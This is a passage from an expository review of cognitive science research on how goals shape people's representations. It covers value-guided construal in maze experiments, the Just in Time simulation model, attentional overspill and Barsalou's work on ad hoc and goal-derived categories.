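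Two more of the rival predictors came from research on how people and animals represent space. One, based on the successor representation, in which a place is coded by the places likely to come after it, measured how much an obstacle overlapped with the routes a person would take if the maze had no obstacles. The other was an obstacle's distance from a bottleneck, a narrow link between two parts of the maze, since people may plan by first aiming for such links. The remaining six were simple cues. Five were an obstacle's distances from the start, the goal, the black walls, the centre of the grid and the path the person took, and the sixth was how late in the journey the person came closest to it.

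Value-guided construal improved the prediction on all nine measures, even with all ten rivals in the statistical model. Ho and colleagues then removed each predictor in turn and measured how much worse the model fitted, using the Akaike information criterion, a score that also penalises a model for each predictor it contains. On every measure, removing value-guided construal worsened the score the most or second most. For recall accuracy in the critical mazes, removing it worsened the score by about 113, more than removing any other predictor did. A difference of 10 usually counts as strong evidence. This number is subject to the same doubt as the earlier significance tests, but the consistency across nine measures is harder to dismiss. Value-guided construal was also one of the two best predictors when used alone, and always belonged to the best pair.

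The comparison is evidence against the idea that people's awareness is entirely a by-product of these two kinds of search, or of distance. It doesn't show that people settle on a construal before they plan, since a method outside the list of ten could produce the same pattern. Chen and colleagues have since used the same maze task to test one such method, a model that adds objects to the construal during planning. An obstacle's position matters as well as its relevance. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2025) reanalysed published maze data alongside new data and found that spatial proximity affects which obstacles people attend to.

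### Getting stuck on a simplification

So far people's simplifications look sensible, but people can also keep using a simplification after it stops being useful. In the 1940s the psychologist Karl Duncker gave people a candle, a book of matches and a box of tacks, and asked them to mount the lit candle on a wall. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it. Many people miss this and try to tack the candle to the wall or stick it there with melted wax. Psychologists call this error functional fixedness, which means overlooking an unfamiliar but useful way to use an object because one is thinking of it in the usual way.

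In an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Ho attributes these people's difficulty to how they represent the task, not to a lack of effort or knowledge. They come up with plenty of ideas, and they accept the solution as soon as they hear it. But they treat the box as a container for tacks, and no amount of planning with that representation will lead them to use it as a shelf.

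Ho, Cohen and Griffiths (2023), in *Rational simplification and rigidity in human planning*, reproduced the error in mazes. The blocks in these mazes had notches, and some notches offered a way through. A person could treat each block as solid and go around it, or represent the notches too, which takes more effort but can reveal a shortcut. Ho compares this to coming across a building on a walk through a city. People could think of the building as a network of rooms and corridors that might lead out the other side, but they usually treat it as one large obstacle because they rarely walk through strangers' homes to get to work.

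In the earlier mazes, participants could only include an obstacle or leave it out, but here they could also represent it coarsely or finely. The researchers still decided what the two levels of detail were.

Participants solved twelve training mazes and then eight test mazes. After training in which the notches were of little use, people tended to keep ignoring them in test mazes where they offered shortcuts. Ho's lecture slides, *Making Sense of Intelligence, both natural and artificial*, give the effect of the training condition in the first study, with 377 adults, as −1.90, with a standard error of 0.17. If this is a change in log odds, the usual scale for a yes-or-no choice, the odds of taking the better route were about one seventh as high after the unhelpful training. The gap narrowed a little over the test mazes, so some people did eventually notice the shortcuts.

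Ho, Cohen and Griffiths explain the error by the mental effort it takes to represent details and to switch from one way of representing the task to another. Value-guided construal already includes the first kind of effort. Ho likens the second to the effort of changing languages in conversation.

Invented numbers show how the effort of representing details and the effort of switching combine. Suppose that representing the notches takes 2 points of effort per maze, switching to a different way of seeing the blocks takes 3, and a shortcut saves 4 steps at 1 point each. A newcomer who has not settled on either way of seeing the blocks gains 2 points by representing the notches, so they should do it. Someone who has ignored notches for twelve mazes would save 4 points but use 5, so for that one maze they do better to keep ignoring them. The effort of representing details explains why people ignore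 useless notches, but explaining why they keep ignoring notches that have become worth representing also requires the effort of switching.

In a computer model, a simulated person starts each maze with one of the two strategies, "blocks only" or "blocks and notches", and either keeps it or changes it. Versions of the model included different costs, and the version with both costs fitted people's choices best. One of these, the cost of complexity, also predicted reaction times. A second study, with 294 adults, supported the same explanation.

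With the invented numbers, however, keeping the old strategy makes sense only for a single maze. Over eight mazes with similar shortcuts, a person who switched at the start would lose 3 points once and gain 2 points in every maze, for a net gain of 13 points. The effort of switching therefore justifies persistence only if people consider just the current maze or don't expect more shortcuts. After twelve mazes of unhelpful notches, it is reasonable to expect the thirteenth to be the same, and people who expect this would ignore the notches even if switching took no effort. It is hard to tell from people's routes alone whether they are reluctant to switch or have learned to expect unhelpful notches.

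On either explanation, the notch experiments add an effect of practice that the ideal planner of the original theory lacks. Two people with the same goal and abilities could represent the same maze differently because they had practised on different mazes.

### One purpose throughout

All of these results come from simple mazes. Those in the 2022 experiments had few obstacles, and except in the mouse version, people could see everything before their first move. Ho and colleagues chose this setup deliberately and compare it to finding a way through a museum with a map. If people can see the whole maze, an obstacle they don't remember is one they could have used in planning but didn't, whereas in a partly hidden maze they might never have known about it. It is an open question whether people's construals come as close to the ideal in a kitchen or a busy street, where there are many more things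 to leave out.

The theory also covers purpose more fully than the experiments do. In every maze of the 2022 study, the model's reward function subtracted 1 for each step until the dot reached the goal, and participants always wanted to get there quickly. The position of the goal changed from maze to maze, which strictly speaking changes the reward function, since a different square ends the penalties. But the starting point and the obstacles changed too. If people attend to different obstacles in two such mazes, the cause could be the new goal, the new layout or both.

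Ho and colleagues compared obstacles within a maze and found that people with one purpose select what is relevant to it. This is expected if construals depend on purpose, but it does not directly test what happens when the purpose changes. Moving only the goal, as in the earlier example where the best construal changed from {A, B} to {C}, would have isolated the effect of the reward, but they did not make this comparison.

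The perception control comes closest to such a test. Its participants looked at the same patterns as the planners for the same length of time, but their aim was to catch a red dot. The planners' memory followed the theory's predictions even after accounting for the control participants' memory. However, catching a red dot gives a person no reason to care about one obstacle more than another. A stronger test would give two groups the same maze but aims that make different obstacles matter, such as reaching the exit quickly and finding a spot out of sight of the entrance.

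## How do people arrive at a construal without considering everything first?

Comparing every possible construal takes more work than keeping everything in mind, so people must have an easier way of reaching a simplified representation. One possibility is that they start with almost nothing and add details as needed. Chen and colleagues turned this idea into a working model, which they call the Just in Time model. The name comes from logistics and computing, where it means putting off a task until just before someone needs the result.

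### Simulating first and representing later

A planner in this model keeps a mental sketchpad of the objects they are representing. In a maze, the sketchpad starts with only the dot, the goal and the central walls that every maze contains. The planner then repeats a cycle:

1. Simulate: imagine the next step of the current plan.
2. Look ahead: check the real scene for anything the imagined movement is about to run into.
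3. Encode: add any such object to the sketchpad.
4. Forget: drop some of the objects that have not mattered for a while.

The planner can start with so little because the scene is still in front of them and serves as an external memory. Chen and colleagues draw on evidence that people's eyes follow the path of an object they are imagining. Someone who imagines walking through a couch is therefore probably looking at the couch, so they can notice the mistake.

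The plans come from a noisy version of A\*, a standard search algorithm that builds routes outward from the start. At each point the algorithm has to pick a square $n$ from which to continue, and it picks with probability

$$P(n) \propto \exp\{-(\alpha_d\, d(n) + \alpha_h\, h(n))\}$$

Here $d(n)$ is the distance from the start to the square, and $h(n)$ is the distance from the square to the goal, ignoring obstacles. The weights $\alpha_d$ and $\alpha_h$ set how much each distance counts. The search avoids only the obstacles on the sketchpad. If the next step of the plan leads into an obstacle that is not yet on the sketchpad, the planner adds it and searches again from their current position.

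In the three-corridor maze from earlier, A blocks the short middle corridor, B blocks the right one, the left one is open, and C stands in a far corner. Without forgetting or noise in the search, a planner who starts with nothing on the sketchpad chooses the middle corridor and imagines moving up it until the next square belongs to A. They add A and search again, and now the left and right corridors look equally good. If they try the left one, the simulation reaches the goal and they finish with {A}. If they try the right one, they run into B, add it, search a third time and finish with {A, B}. Over many runs, the planner represents A every time, B half the time and C never.

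Value-guided construal also includes A and leaves out C, but it nearly always includes B. In the Just in Time model, a planner who happens to try the left corridor first never finds out about B and doesn't need to. This planner also searches only two or three times, whereas comparing all the construals means planning eight times.

The Just in Time model represents fewer objects on average because it checks the scene along the way, so it doesn't need to guard against missing an obstacle at the start. In one of the random mazes that Chen and colleagues generated, the ideal construal contained every object, while the Just in Time planner represented only about half of them. The ideal planner in that comparison had to choose one construal and keep it, so overlooking a single obstacle could leave it stuck forever.

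### Refitting the maze data

Chen and colleagues fitted the Just in Time model to all nine measures from the original maze experiments. They compared it with the best-fitting version of value-guided construal, in which the planner can revise the construal at every step. The Just in Time model correlated better with people's responses on every measure. The table gives the three results they report in most detail. The error is the root mean square difference between prediction and response, on a scale from 0 to 1.

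| Measure | Just in Time: correlation | Value-guided: correlation | Just in Time: error | Value-guided: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, critical mazes | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Uncovered or not, first twelve mazes | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Uncovered or not, critical mazes | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

The two models predict recall about equally well, and their recall predictions correlate at 0.95. The large differences come from the experiments in which people uncovered obstacles with the mouse. Only the Just in Time model describes how people search for relevant obstacles, so the gap is better evidence about how people explore a maze than about what they keep in mind afterwards. The gap for the critical mazes may also be slightly overstated. In Ho and colleagues' fit, value-guided construal explained 61% of the variation on that measure, which corresponds to a correlation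 of about 0.78.

On six of the nine measures, the best-fitting value of the weight $\alpha_h$ was negative, which means that the simulated search is biased toward squares further from the goal. People who want to reach the goal quickly presumably don't plan this way. The negative weight may instead reflect something else, such as people looking around the whole maze before settling on a route.

The weights also matter for the claim that the model is efficient. Chen and colleagues compared planning methods on random mazes and found that theirs scored best at most settings. For this comparison, they used a search that leans towards the goal and a planner who forgets nothing. None of the nine fits to human data has those settings for search and memory. Chen and colleagues have therefore shown that one version of the model is efficient and that other versions match people, but not yet that a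 single version does both.

### Predicting where a ball will land

Mazes make it hard to distinguish the two theories. A planner who overlooks an obstacle on their route gets stuck, so almost any obstacle they encounter in imagination also affects the outcome. Chen and colleagues therefore used a task where an object can be in the way without changing the outcome. *["Just In Time" representations for mental simulation in intuitive physics]*, an earlier conference paper, found that people best remember the obstacles a falling ball is most likely to hit.

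 The new experiments build on that paper.

In the first experiment, 220 people saw a still picture of a ball hanging above an array of obstacles. They clicked ten times on the ground to show where they thought the ball would land. On a third of the trials, they then saw one obstacle in two positions, its true position and another a short distance away, and moved a slider towards the one they remembered.

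The model's simulator here is a physics engine with some randomness in where the ball starts and how it bounces. The planner encodes any obstacle that enters a small circle around the imagined ball. Chen and colleagues also had to adapt value-guided construal, because this task doesn't involve choosing a route. In their version, a good construal has few objects and predicts nearly the same landing points as a simulation with every object.

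The Just in Time model's predictions correlated with recall at 0.87, and those of value-guided construal at 0.82. After statistically removing what the two have in common, the correlations were 0.49 for the Just in Time model and only 0.08 for value-guided construal. The Just in Time model therefore predicted almost everything that value-guided construal predicted correctly in this task.

Chen and colleagues ran two further experiments, with 100 people each, to test whether people were simply remembering whatever they had looked at. In one, an obstacle's colour showed whether it was solid or the ball would pass through it. People remembered solid obstacles better, especially those the ball would hit early. In the other, swapping a teleporter's entrance and exit changed the ball's path but left the picture almost the same. People answered correctly about 69% of the time for obstacles the ball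 would hit, and no better than chance for those it would miss.

### Collisions that change nothing

The experiment that separates the theories had 50 participants, who predicted which of five buckets the ball would fall into. Chen and colleagues built the scenes around two kinds of obstacle:

- A "counterfactually irrelevant" obstacle is one that the ball is certain to hit, but the other obstacles guide the ball into the same bucket whether or not it is there.
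- A "counterfactually relevant" obstacle is one that the ball hits only about half the time, but hitting it sends the ball into a different bucket.

According to value-guided construal, people should represent the relevant obstacles and leave out the irrelevant ones, because including the irrelevant ones does not improve the prediction. The Just in Time model implies the opposite, because the irrelevant obstacles appear in every simulation and the relevant ones in only half of them.

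People remembered the irrelevant obstacles better. With the same settings as in the 220-person experiment, the Just in Time model's predictions correlated with recall at 0.84. Value-guided construal's predictions correlated at −0.65, so the obstacles it ranked as most worth representing tended to be the ones people remembered worst.

A defender of value-guided construal could reply that people have to imagine a collision before they can tell that it makes no difference. They would then almost unavoidably have some memory of the obstacle, even if they dropped it from the representation they ended up using. But this reply also weakens the evidence for value-guided construal. Ho and colleagues inferred people's construals in the mazes from what they remembered. If people also remember obstacles they considered and discarded, those results no longer show which obstacles they planned with.

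Ho and colleagues argued against the idea that selective awareness is only a side effect of searching a fully represented maze. In the Just in Time model, awareness also depends on what the simulation encounters, but the representation itself is simplified because the planner never represents the rest of the maze.

### Noticing what lies next to what matters

An obstacle's neighbours also affect whether people notice it. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* (eLife, July 2026), da Silva Castanheira and colleagues reanalysed the awareness ratings of 323 people from the first two maze experiments and also tested 35 people in a laboratory. The laboratory participants studied each maze for six seconds while looking at its centre, then solved it from memory after the obstacles had vanished. An eye tracker checked their gaze, so differences in awareness could not come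 from looking directly at some obstacles for longer.

The researchers predicted each person's rating of an obstacle from their ratings of the other obstacles, ranked from nearest to furthest. In the first experiment, the coefficients for the two nearest neighbours were 0.26 and 0.29. If someone rated the nearest neighbour one point higher, their rating of the obstacle was on average about a quarter of a point higher, with the other ratings held constant. The coefficients for the two furthest obstacles were both −0.13. The pattern was the same in the laboratory data, where the coefficient was 0.19 for the nearest neighbour and −0.29 for the furthest.

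The effect remained after the researchers accounted for the predictions of value-guided construal. They call it attentional overspill, meaning that attention to a relevant obstacle spreads to whatever is nearby, so people also become aware of obstacles that don't matter. The effect varied considerably between people, and some showed hardly any. Those with the strongest effect also tended to have the most selective awareness, rating their awareness of some obstacles very high and of others very low.

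Attention may not be the only explanation. Someone who imagines a route up the right side of a maze will meet several obstacles there and none on the left, so their awareness of neighbouring obstacles would rise and fall together even without overspill. In the reports published with the attention study, an eLife reviewer similarly suggested that people might mentally trace a path and spread their attention along it. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues replied that path-tracing alone cannot explain why people often notice relevant obstacles far from the route, but they accepted that their data do not rule out path-tracing.

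The study also relies on awareness ratings. In the original experiments, these ratings overlapped heavily with what people reported after only looking at a maze. In support of the ratings, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues found that the obstacles people rated highly were largely the ones others recalled correctly (rank correlation 0.86).

### Mazes with everything on one side

People can concentrate on the left or right half of what they see more easily than on scattered places in both. The researchers therefore expected people to come closer to the ideal construal when the relevant obstacles were all on one side. They measured this with an index:

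$$\text{lateralisation} = \frac{\text{relevance}_{\text{left}} - \text{relevance}_{\text{right}}}{\text{relevance}_{\text{left}} + \text{relevance}_{\text{right}}}$$

The relevance of each side is the sum of the probabilities that value-guided construal assigns to the obstacles on that side. A maze with twice as much relevance on the left as on the right scores 1/3, and an evenly balanced maze scores 0.

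In all three sets of data, awareness followed value-guided construal more closely in more lateralised mazes. The effect was small (interaction coefficient 0.01, standard error about 0.003). Which side the relevant obstacles were on made no difference, but an equivalent test for the top and bottom halves gave inconsistent results. However, in three of the twelve lateralised mazes in the laboratory, people on average paid more attention to the wrong side.

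Some people favoured one side whatever the maze required. The more a person's awareness leaned to one side in lateralised mazes, the more it leaned that way in balanced ones, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Two people with the same maze and goal can therefore differ consistently in what they notice.

Participants in the laboratory solved mazes faster on trials where their awareness departed further from the predictions of value-guided construal. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues suggest that lateralisation affects both awareness and speed. Almost everyone also solved the mazes well, which left little variation to explain. Still, the finding does not support the idea that people plan better when their construal is closer to the ideal.

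### Adding a spotlight to the ideal construal

To build overspill into the theory, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues averaged each obstacle's probability with those of its neighbours:

$$P_{\text{spotlight}}(i) = \frac{P(i) + \text{mean of } P \text{ over neighbours of } i}{2}$$

An obstacle's neighbours are the other obstacles within three squares of it, and an obstacle with no neighbours keeps its original probability. If an irrelevant obstacle has a probability of 0 and its only neighbour has a probability of 1, the irrelevant obstacle's probability rises to 0.5. The formula is crude because, if the relevant obstacle has no other neighbours either, its probability falls to 0.5, and the model predicts that people will be equally aware of both.

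Even so, the revised model fitted better in all three sets of data. Its score on the Bayesian information criterion, which works much like the Akaike criterion, improved by 85, 203 and 71. In the laboratory data, the score improved by 162 for the balanced mazes but worsened by 42 for the lateralised ones. Fitting the width of the spotlight to each person improved the predictions much further, although the researchers couldn't choose a width from the ratings of seven of the 35 participants.

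The spotlight model predicts what people notice but can't explain how they come to notice it. Another reviewer of the attention study pointed out that the model first computes the best representation and then corrupts it, which a mind is unlikely to do. The model also requires all the computation needed to find the best construal. The researchers agree that value-guided construal doesn't plausibly describe the mental process. They speculate that attention first narrows the candidates by their rough position, and that something like the Just in Time process then selects among them. Nobody has yet built a model that combines these two steps.

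### How much the goal decides

The goal still strongly influences the construal in the Just in Time model, because it determines where the simulation heads. Suppose again that the goal moves into C's corner of the three-corridor maze. The planner imagines taking the direct route, runs into C, adds it to the construal and finds a way around. The final construal is {C}, and the planner never encounters A or B. Value-guided construal predicts the same result, so in both theories a change of reward alone can replace one construal with a completely different one.

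But the same reward can also produce different construals. With the goal back at the end of the corridors, one planner ends up with {A} and another with {A, B}, only because they tried different corridors first. If a fourth obstacle stood beside A, people would likely notice it too because of overspill, although it doesn't affect the plan.

The theories also differ on whether the size of the reward affects the construal. In value-guided construal, raising the stakes can make an extra detail worth representing. In the maze version of the Just in Time model, the planner encodes whatever they are about to run into, regardless of how much reward they would lose by overlooking it. Doubling every reward would therefore leave their construal unchanged. An experiment that varied only the stakes, in a task where oversights cause small losses, would test this difference.

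The expression $\phi^*(E, R, L)$ from earlier gives the best abstraction for an environment, a reward and a set of limits. A person's actual representation can differ from it. The shape of a person's attention could count as one of their limits, but which corridor they happen to try first is not part of the environment, the reward or the limits. Human construals therefore depend on the goal without being determined by it, and one cannot infer a person's purpose directly from what they noticed.

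Researchers who work with value-guided construal have partly accepted this. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, whose authors include Ho, cites the attention study and adds a bias term $H$ to the rule for choosing a construal:

$$P(C \mid s) \propto \exp\{\mathrm{VOR}(s, C) + H_\lambda(s, C)\}$$

The bias can reflect how eye-catching an object is, as with an orange traffic cone, or habits from past experience. A driver from North Dakota may have learned to watch for ice, while one from southern California may tend to ignore it. If the bias against ice is 10 points per patch, and representing any object subtracts 1 point, representing a patch is still worthwhile, but only if it improves the outcome by more than 11 points.

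The paper appeared in October 2025, before the Just in Time model, so it doesn't address the falling-ball results. The driver in its model also chooses one construal at the start and keeps it, which the researchers list as a limitation.

### Scenes that a glance cannot settle

The Just in Time model succeeded partly because of the tasks it was tested on. Chen and colleagues point out that the scenes were static, that people had to follow only one object, and that at most a handful of others mattered. While planning or making predictions, people could also see the scene or uncover it with the mouse. Objects affected one another only at close range, so looking at the next square or the area around the ball was enough to find what mattered. A person who looked only one step ahead would miss the relevance of a switch at a building's entrance that unlocks a door three floors up.

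Experience could help people form a construal. Chen and colleagues give the example of planning a route through one's home town, where a few useful landmarks come to mind before any simulation begins. They expect that people in familiar places combine remembered construals with looking ahead, but their experiments used only unfamiliar scenes.

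## How do goals create categories?

In the maze studies, the researchers supplied the obstacles and people only had to select among them. Planning can also require people to group things that have little in common. To someone deciding what to carry out of a burning house, a child, a dog and a stereo belong together as things to save. Barsalou (1983), in *Ad hoc categories*, studied groupings like this one, which people form to achieve a goal.

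Ad hoc categories differ from categories such as birds or furniture, which psychologists call taxonomic. Taxonomic categories follow clusters of features that tend to occur together. An animal with feathers is much more likely to fly and build nests than to have gills, so birds resemble one another and differ from fish. Ad hoc categories cut across these clusters. A dog has far more in common with a fox than with a stereo, but the dog and the stereo both belong to the category of things to save from a fire, and the fox does not.

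### Clear examples from a category nobody has stored

By the early 1980s, psychologists knew that people consider some members of a taxonomic category more typical than others. A chair, for instance, is more typical furniture than a bookcase. Barsalou wanted to know whether this is also true of ad hoc categories, or whether people consider all their members equally typical.

In his first experiment, 12 undergraduates read short stories about people with goals, such as a man hiding from the Mafia. For each story they saw six items, circled those that belonged to a category serving the goal, and ranked all six from best example to worst. The average correlation between two people's rankings was about 0.87, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement. Some of this agreement came from items that were obviously poor examples, such as "get convicted for murder" as a way to make friends.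 Among the clear members alone, the average correlation was 0.54.

Barsalou then compared nine ad hoc categories with nine taxonomic ones. Some students listed examples of each category, and others judged how typical the examples were. The table gives the main results, along with recall from a later experiment that used similar categories.

| Measure | Taxonomic | Ad hoc |
|---|---|---|
| Different examples among 80 answers | 20.3 | 37.0 |
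| Share of people who gave the most popular example | 84% | 56% |
| Examples written down in 15 seconds | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| Words recalled from a studied list | 58% | 42% |
| Agreement on typicality, ratings | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Agreement on typicality, rankings | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The first four measures depend on memory, and people did worse with ad hoc categories on all of them. They agreed about typicality about equally well for both types. Nine categories of each type are too few to rule out a difference, but the small gaps in the last two rows are in opposite directions.

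The recall experiment shows how weakly people store ad hoc categories. Thirty-six students studied 48 words in 12 groups of four. A third of the students saw taxonomic groups, a third saw ad hoc groups with labels such as "plunder taken by conquerors", and a third saw groups of unrelated words. Students later recalled at least one word from an average of 9.4 taxonomic groups, but from only 7.3 ad hoc groups, the same as for unrelated words. The ad hoc labels helped a little once a student had remembered something from a group. Students then recalled 2.7 of its four words, compared with 2.2 when the words were unrelated.

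Barsalou doubts that category size fully explains why people's examples varied more for ad hoc categories than for taxonomic ones, though ad hoc categories may have more members. Taxonomic categories averaged about one example that at least 16 of the 20 students gave, while no ad hoc category had any. Category size also can't easily explain the recall results, since every group on the list had four words.

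Seeing an object rarely brings an ad hoc category to mind either. In the last experiment, students found it hard to name the category that a list of items belonged to until they learned the goal from a story. Barsalou thinks this is useful, because a person who thought of emergency firewood and doorstops whenever they saw a chair would be constantly distracted.

The 1983 experiments provide less evidence about goals than the paper's examples suggest. Several of the categories, such as "things that can float" and "things that have a smell", serve no obvious purpose, and the students who judged typicality in the comparison with taxonomic categories did not read any stories. The results show that a category can have better and worse examples even though its members don't resemble one another, but they don't show what makes one example better than another.

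### Ideals and averages

In *Ideals, central tendency, and frequency of instantiation as determinants of graded structure* (1985), Barsalou compared taxonomic categories with goal-derived ones, meaning any category that exists to serve a goal, whether a person has just made it up or has used it for years. He considered three explanations of typicality.

One was central tendency, or how similar a member is on average to the other members of its category. For a category with $n$ members, the central tendency of a member $x$ is

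$$\mathrm{CT}(x) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{y \neq x} \mathrm{sim}(x, y)$$

where $\mathrm{sim}(x, y)$ is the similarity between $x$ and another member $y$. Another was closeness to an ideal, meaning the feature value that would best serve the goal. For foods to eat on a diet, the ideal is zero calories. The third was how often people think they encounter something as a member of the category.

The first two explanations can produce very different rankings. Suppose the diet foods are celery, apples, plain yoghurt, boiled rice and chicken breast, with roughly 15, 50, 60, 130 and 165 calories per 100 grams. If calories are the only feature, yoghurt has the highest central tendency, because it differs from the other four foods by an average of 57.5 calories. Celery differs from the others by an average of about 86 calories and comes fourth. But celery comes first if the foods are ranked by closeness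 to the ideal.

In Barsalou's first experiment, central tendency predicted typicality in taxonomic categories but not in goal-derived ones. Frequency and closeness to ideals both predicted it substantially, and equally well for the two types of category. General familiarity made no difference. It differs from frequency, which here means how often people encounter something as a member of the category. Most people know bread well, for example, but seldom encounter it as a diet food.

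Ideals and frequency are hard to separate in everyday life. Low-calorie foods serve a dieter's goal, so dieters choose them and encounter them more often as diet foods. A correlation can't show whether the ideal or the frequency makes celery seem typical. Barsalou's second experiment addressed part of this problem by showing that ideals and central tendency each have a causal effect on typicality. It also showed that a category's typicality gradient can change with context.

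Ideals also matter in taxonomic categories. In a 2026 entry on ad hoc categories for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Barsalou notes that being highly nutritious makes something a better example of a vegetable, as does resembling other vegetables. Researchers have also found that ideals influence categories of people and consumer products, and how people with different backgrounds judge trees. Purpose therefore seems to influence even categories that follow the clusters of features in the world, although it doesn't determine on its own what belongs in them.

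Barsalou's 1983 paper already offered a possible explanation for why central tendency fails to predict typicality in goal-derived categories. He assumed that people judge typicality in every category by comparing a member with their concept of the category. For birds, the concept is something like an average of all the birds they know. For things not to eat on a diet, it contains only what matters for losing weight, which is being edible and high in calories. Other properties don't count in the comparison, so a cake's typicality doesn't depend on whether it looks or tastes like the other forbidden foods.

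### How a plan produces a category

An ideal explains which members of a category are good examples, but not where the category comes from. In a 1991 chapter, which he summarises in the encyclopedia entry, Barsalou proposed that people learn what birds are by seeing many birds and noticing what they share, but build an ad hoc category by starting from a plan that still has gaps in it.

The plan begins as a frame, which is a person's general knowledge of an activity, with slots that they have to fill. The frame for a trip has slots for the destination, the means of transport and the things to pack. Barsalou's example is someone in Glasgow planning a holiday, who fills the destination slot as follows:

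1. They add a constraint, which every candidate has to meet. The destination must be reachable by train, which rules out New York.
2. They add an optimisation, which makes some candidates better than others. The journey should have as few stops as possible.
3. They use the refined slot as a concept and think of places that fit it, such as Inverness, London, Brussels and Paris.
4. They choose one of these places, say Inverness, and the slot is full.

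This account fits well with the research on ideals. The constraint determines what belongs to the category, and the optimisation provides an ideal for ranking the members. If a stop means a change of trains, the ideal destination has a direct service. Inverness and London have one, so they are better examples than Brussels and Paris, which require a change in London.

If the traveller now decides to spend the holiday practising French, Brussels and Paris still qualify, but Inverness and London no longer do. Only the purpose has changed, not the railways or what the traveller knows about the cities, so these categories depend on the reward, as construals do.

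Thinking of places that fit the slot is hard because a new category has no list of members in memory. Barsalou suggested in 1983 that people borrow members from categories they already know and test them one at a time. Someone looking for a restaurant where they can watch the sunset might go through the local Indian restaurants and then the seafood restaurants, checking each for large windows that face west. This takes longer than recalling a stored list, which would explain why students wrote down fewer examples of ad hoc categories in 15 seconds.

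People can also make the concept itself from familiar parts. They might add a property to an existing concept, as when someone furnishing an office looks for a desk with a large surface, or remove one, as when a dieter orders a salad without dressing. Someone who wants to prevent fires might start from a property alone and look for anything flammable near a heat source.

People can solve a problem by seeing an object as a member of a new category. In Duncker's candle puzzle, for example, they find the solution once they include the box of tacks among the things that could hold up a candle. Chrysikou (2006), cited in Barsalou's encyclopedia entry, found that training people to form goal-derived categories made them better at solving problems.

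### From a single use to a word

An ad hoc category can become established in memory through repeated use. Someone packing for their first camping trip has to work out what to take, but after ten trips they remember the list. The category still groups things with dissimilar features, such as matches, socks and a tin opener, but the person no longer has to construct it.

Barsalou and Brian Ross tested this change in unpublished work that the 1983 paper describes. They built on an earlier finding that people who study a list with, say, three birds and nine tools can estimate quite accurately how many members of each category it contained, even without being warned that they would have to. The usual explanation is that each word automatically brings its category to mind and people keep a rough count. Ross and Barsalou found that people could not do this for ad hoc categories at first. After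 working with the categories repeatedly for a week, people estimated the numbers as well as they did for taxonomic categories.

Practice can therefore give an ad hoc category much the same place in memory as a taxonomic one, at least by this measure. How well people store each type seems to depend on how often they use it. Taxonomic categories also have to become established in memory. Barsalou cites Horton (1982), who found that young children who had not yet formed strong memories of ordinary categories did worse on standard tests that used those categories.

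Some goal-derived categories are so useful to a whole community that they have names. Barsalou's main example is food. Apples, salmon and bread come from three unrelated groups (plants, animals and manufactured things), and most members of those groups are not food. The frame for eating brings them together because it has a slot for things that are edible, nutritious and tasty. The frame for buying similarly produces the categories of buyer, seller, merchandise and payment. Buyers share a role in a transaction rather than a particular appearance or anatomy.

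Learning a named category saves people much of the work of constructing it themselves. A child who learns the word "food" acquires a grouping that earlier generations formed for a purpose, and may never notice that purpose. It is unclear how much of human vocabulary began this way, but the examples suggest that a purpose can influence how people categorize things long after they needed to think about it.

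### Two ways of sorting the same foods

Foods also belong to several smaller categories at once. An apple is both a fruit and a snack. In *Food for thought*, Ross and Murphy (1999) ran seven studies of how people manage such overlapping categories. They distinguished taxonomic categories, such as vegetables and meats, from script categories, such as breakfast foods and snacks, which group foods by the situations in which people eat them.

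When people sorted foods into groups, they mostly followed taxonomic categories, but script categories also influenced their groupings. Ross and Murphy then measured how readily each type of category came to mind by asking people to rate the similarity of foods with and without category labels and by timing their responses after a prompt. Taxonomic categories were the most accessible, followed by script categories and then new ad hoc categories. We would expect this order if repeated use makes a category more accessible, although the categories may also have differed in other ways, such as how similar their members are.

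In the last two studies, people used both types of category to infer the properties of foods, but found them useful for different inferences. For instance, knowing that an apple is a fruit helps a person guess what nutrients it contains, while knowing that it is a snack is more helpful for guessing when someone will eat it.

People can keep more than one way of dividing up foods and use whichever suits their current purpose. So if two people are categorizing the same foods differently, that is only weak evidence that they lack each other's categories. A nutritionist and a caterer may sort the food in a kitchen differently, but each could probably sort it the other's way if asked.

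### Are all concepts ad hoc?

Casasanto and Lupyan go further than Barsalou and argue that people construct every concept afresh each time they use it. In *Ad hoc cognition* (2011), they suggest that the stability of concepts, categories and word meanings is an illusion, and that no one ever has exactly the same idea twice. They developed the argument in a 2015 chapter, *All concepts are ad hoc concepts*.

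The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett holds a similar view. In an essay for the Psychonomic Society, *Ad hoc concepts as a fundamental operating principle of the brain?*, she describes the brain as constantly constructing categories that fit the needs of the moment. On her account, categorising is part of how the brain processes signals from the start, rather than a last step after perception. *Concepts and goals*, a page of notes to her book *How Emotions Are Made*, uses apples as an example. Depending on the situation, a person asked about apples might think of how they taste with caramel, how they look in a gift basket, or the features of a Macintosh computer.

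In the encyclopedia entry, Barsalou objects to using one term for two different phenomena. One is that people represent any category differently from one occasion to the next. The other is that people sometimes form categories that cut across the clusters of features in the world, because a goal requires it. He doesn't dispute that concepts vary, which he argued himself in the 1980s. In 2015, he and two colleagues wrote that concepts have no cores at all.

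Whether a concept changes with context is a separate question from whether its members are alike. A person may think of pigeons when someone mentions birds in a city square and of gulls when someone mentions birds on a beach, but pigeons and gulls still belong together because they are alike. A camper's packing list may hardly have changed in 20 years, although it includes matches and socks, which are nothing alike. If researchers called every concept "ad hoc", they would need another term for what is unusual about the camper's list.

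The broader usage has nevertheless spread. Athanasopoulos, Flecken and Vanek (2026), in *Ad hoc concepts and linguistic relativity*, use it to reinterpret research on whether the language people speak affects how they think.

Apart from the terminology, the two sides disagree about how much stays the same between uses. Dieciuc and Folstein (2018), in *Typicality*, review evidence for a stable structure in memory. People with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of what things are, may fail to recognise a penguin as a bird but accept a butterfly as one, and may draw a camel without a hump or a duck with four legs. They forget what is distinctive about unusual animals and remember what most animals share, as one would expect if long-term memory follows the clusters of features in the world.

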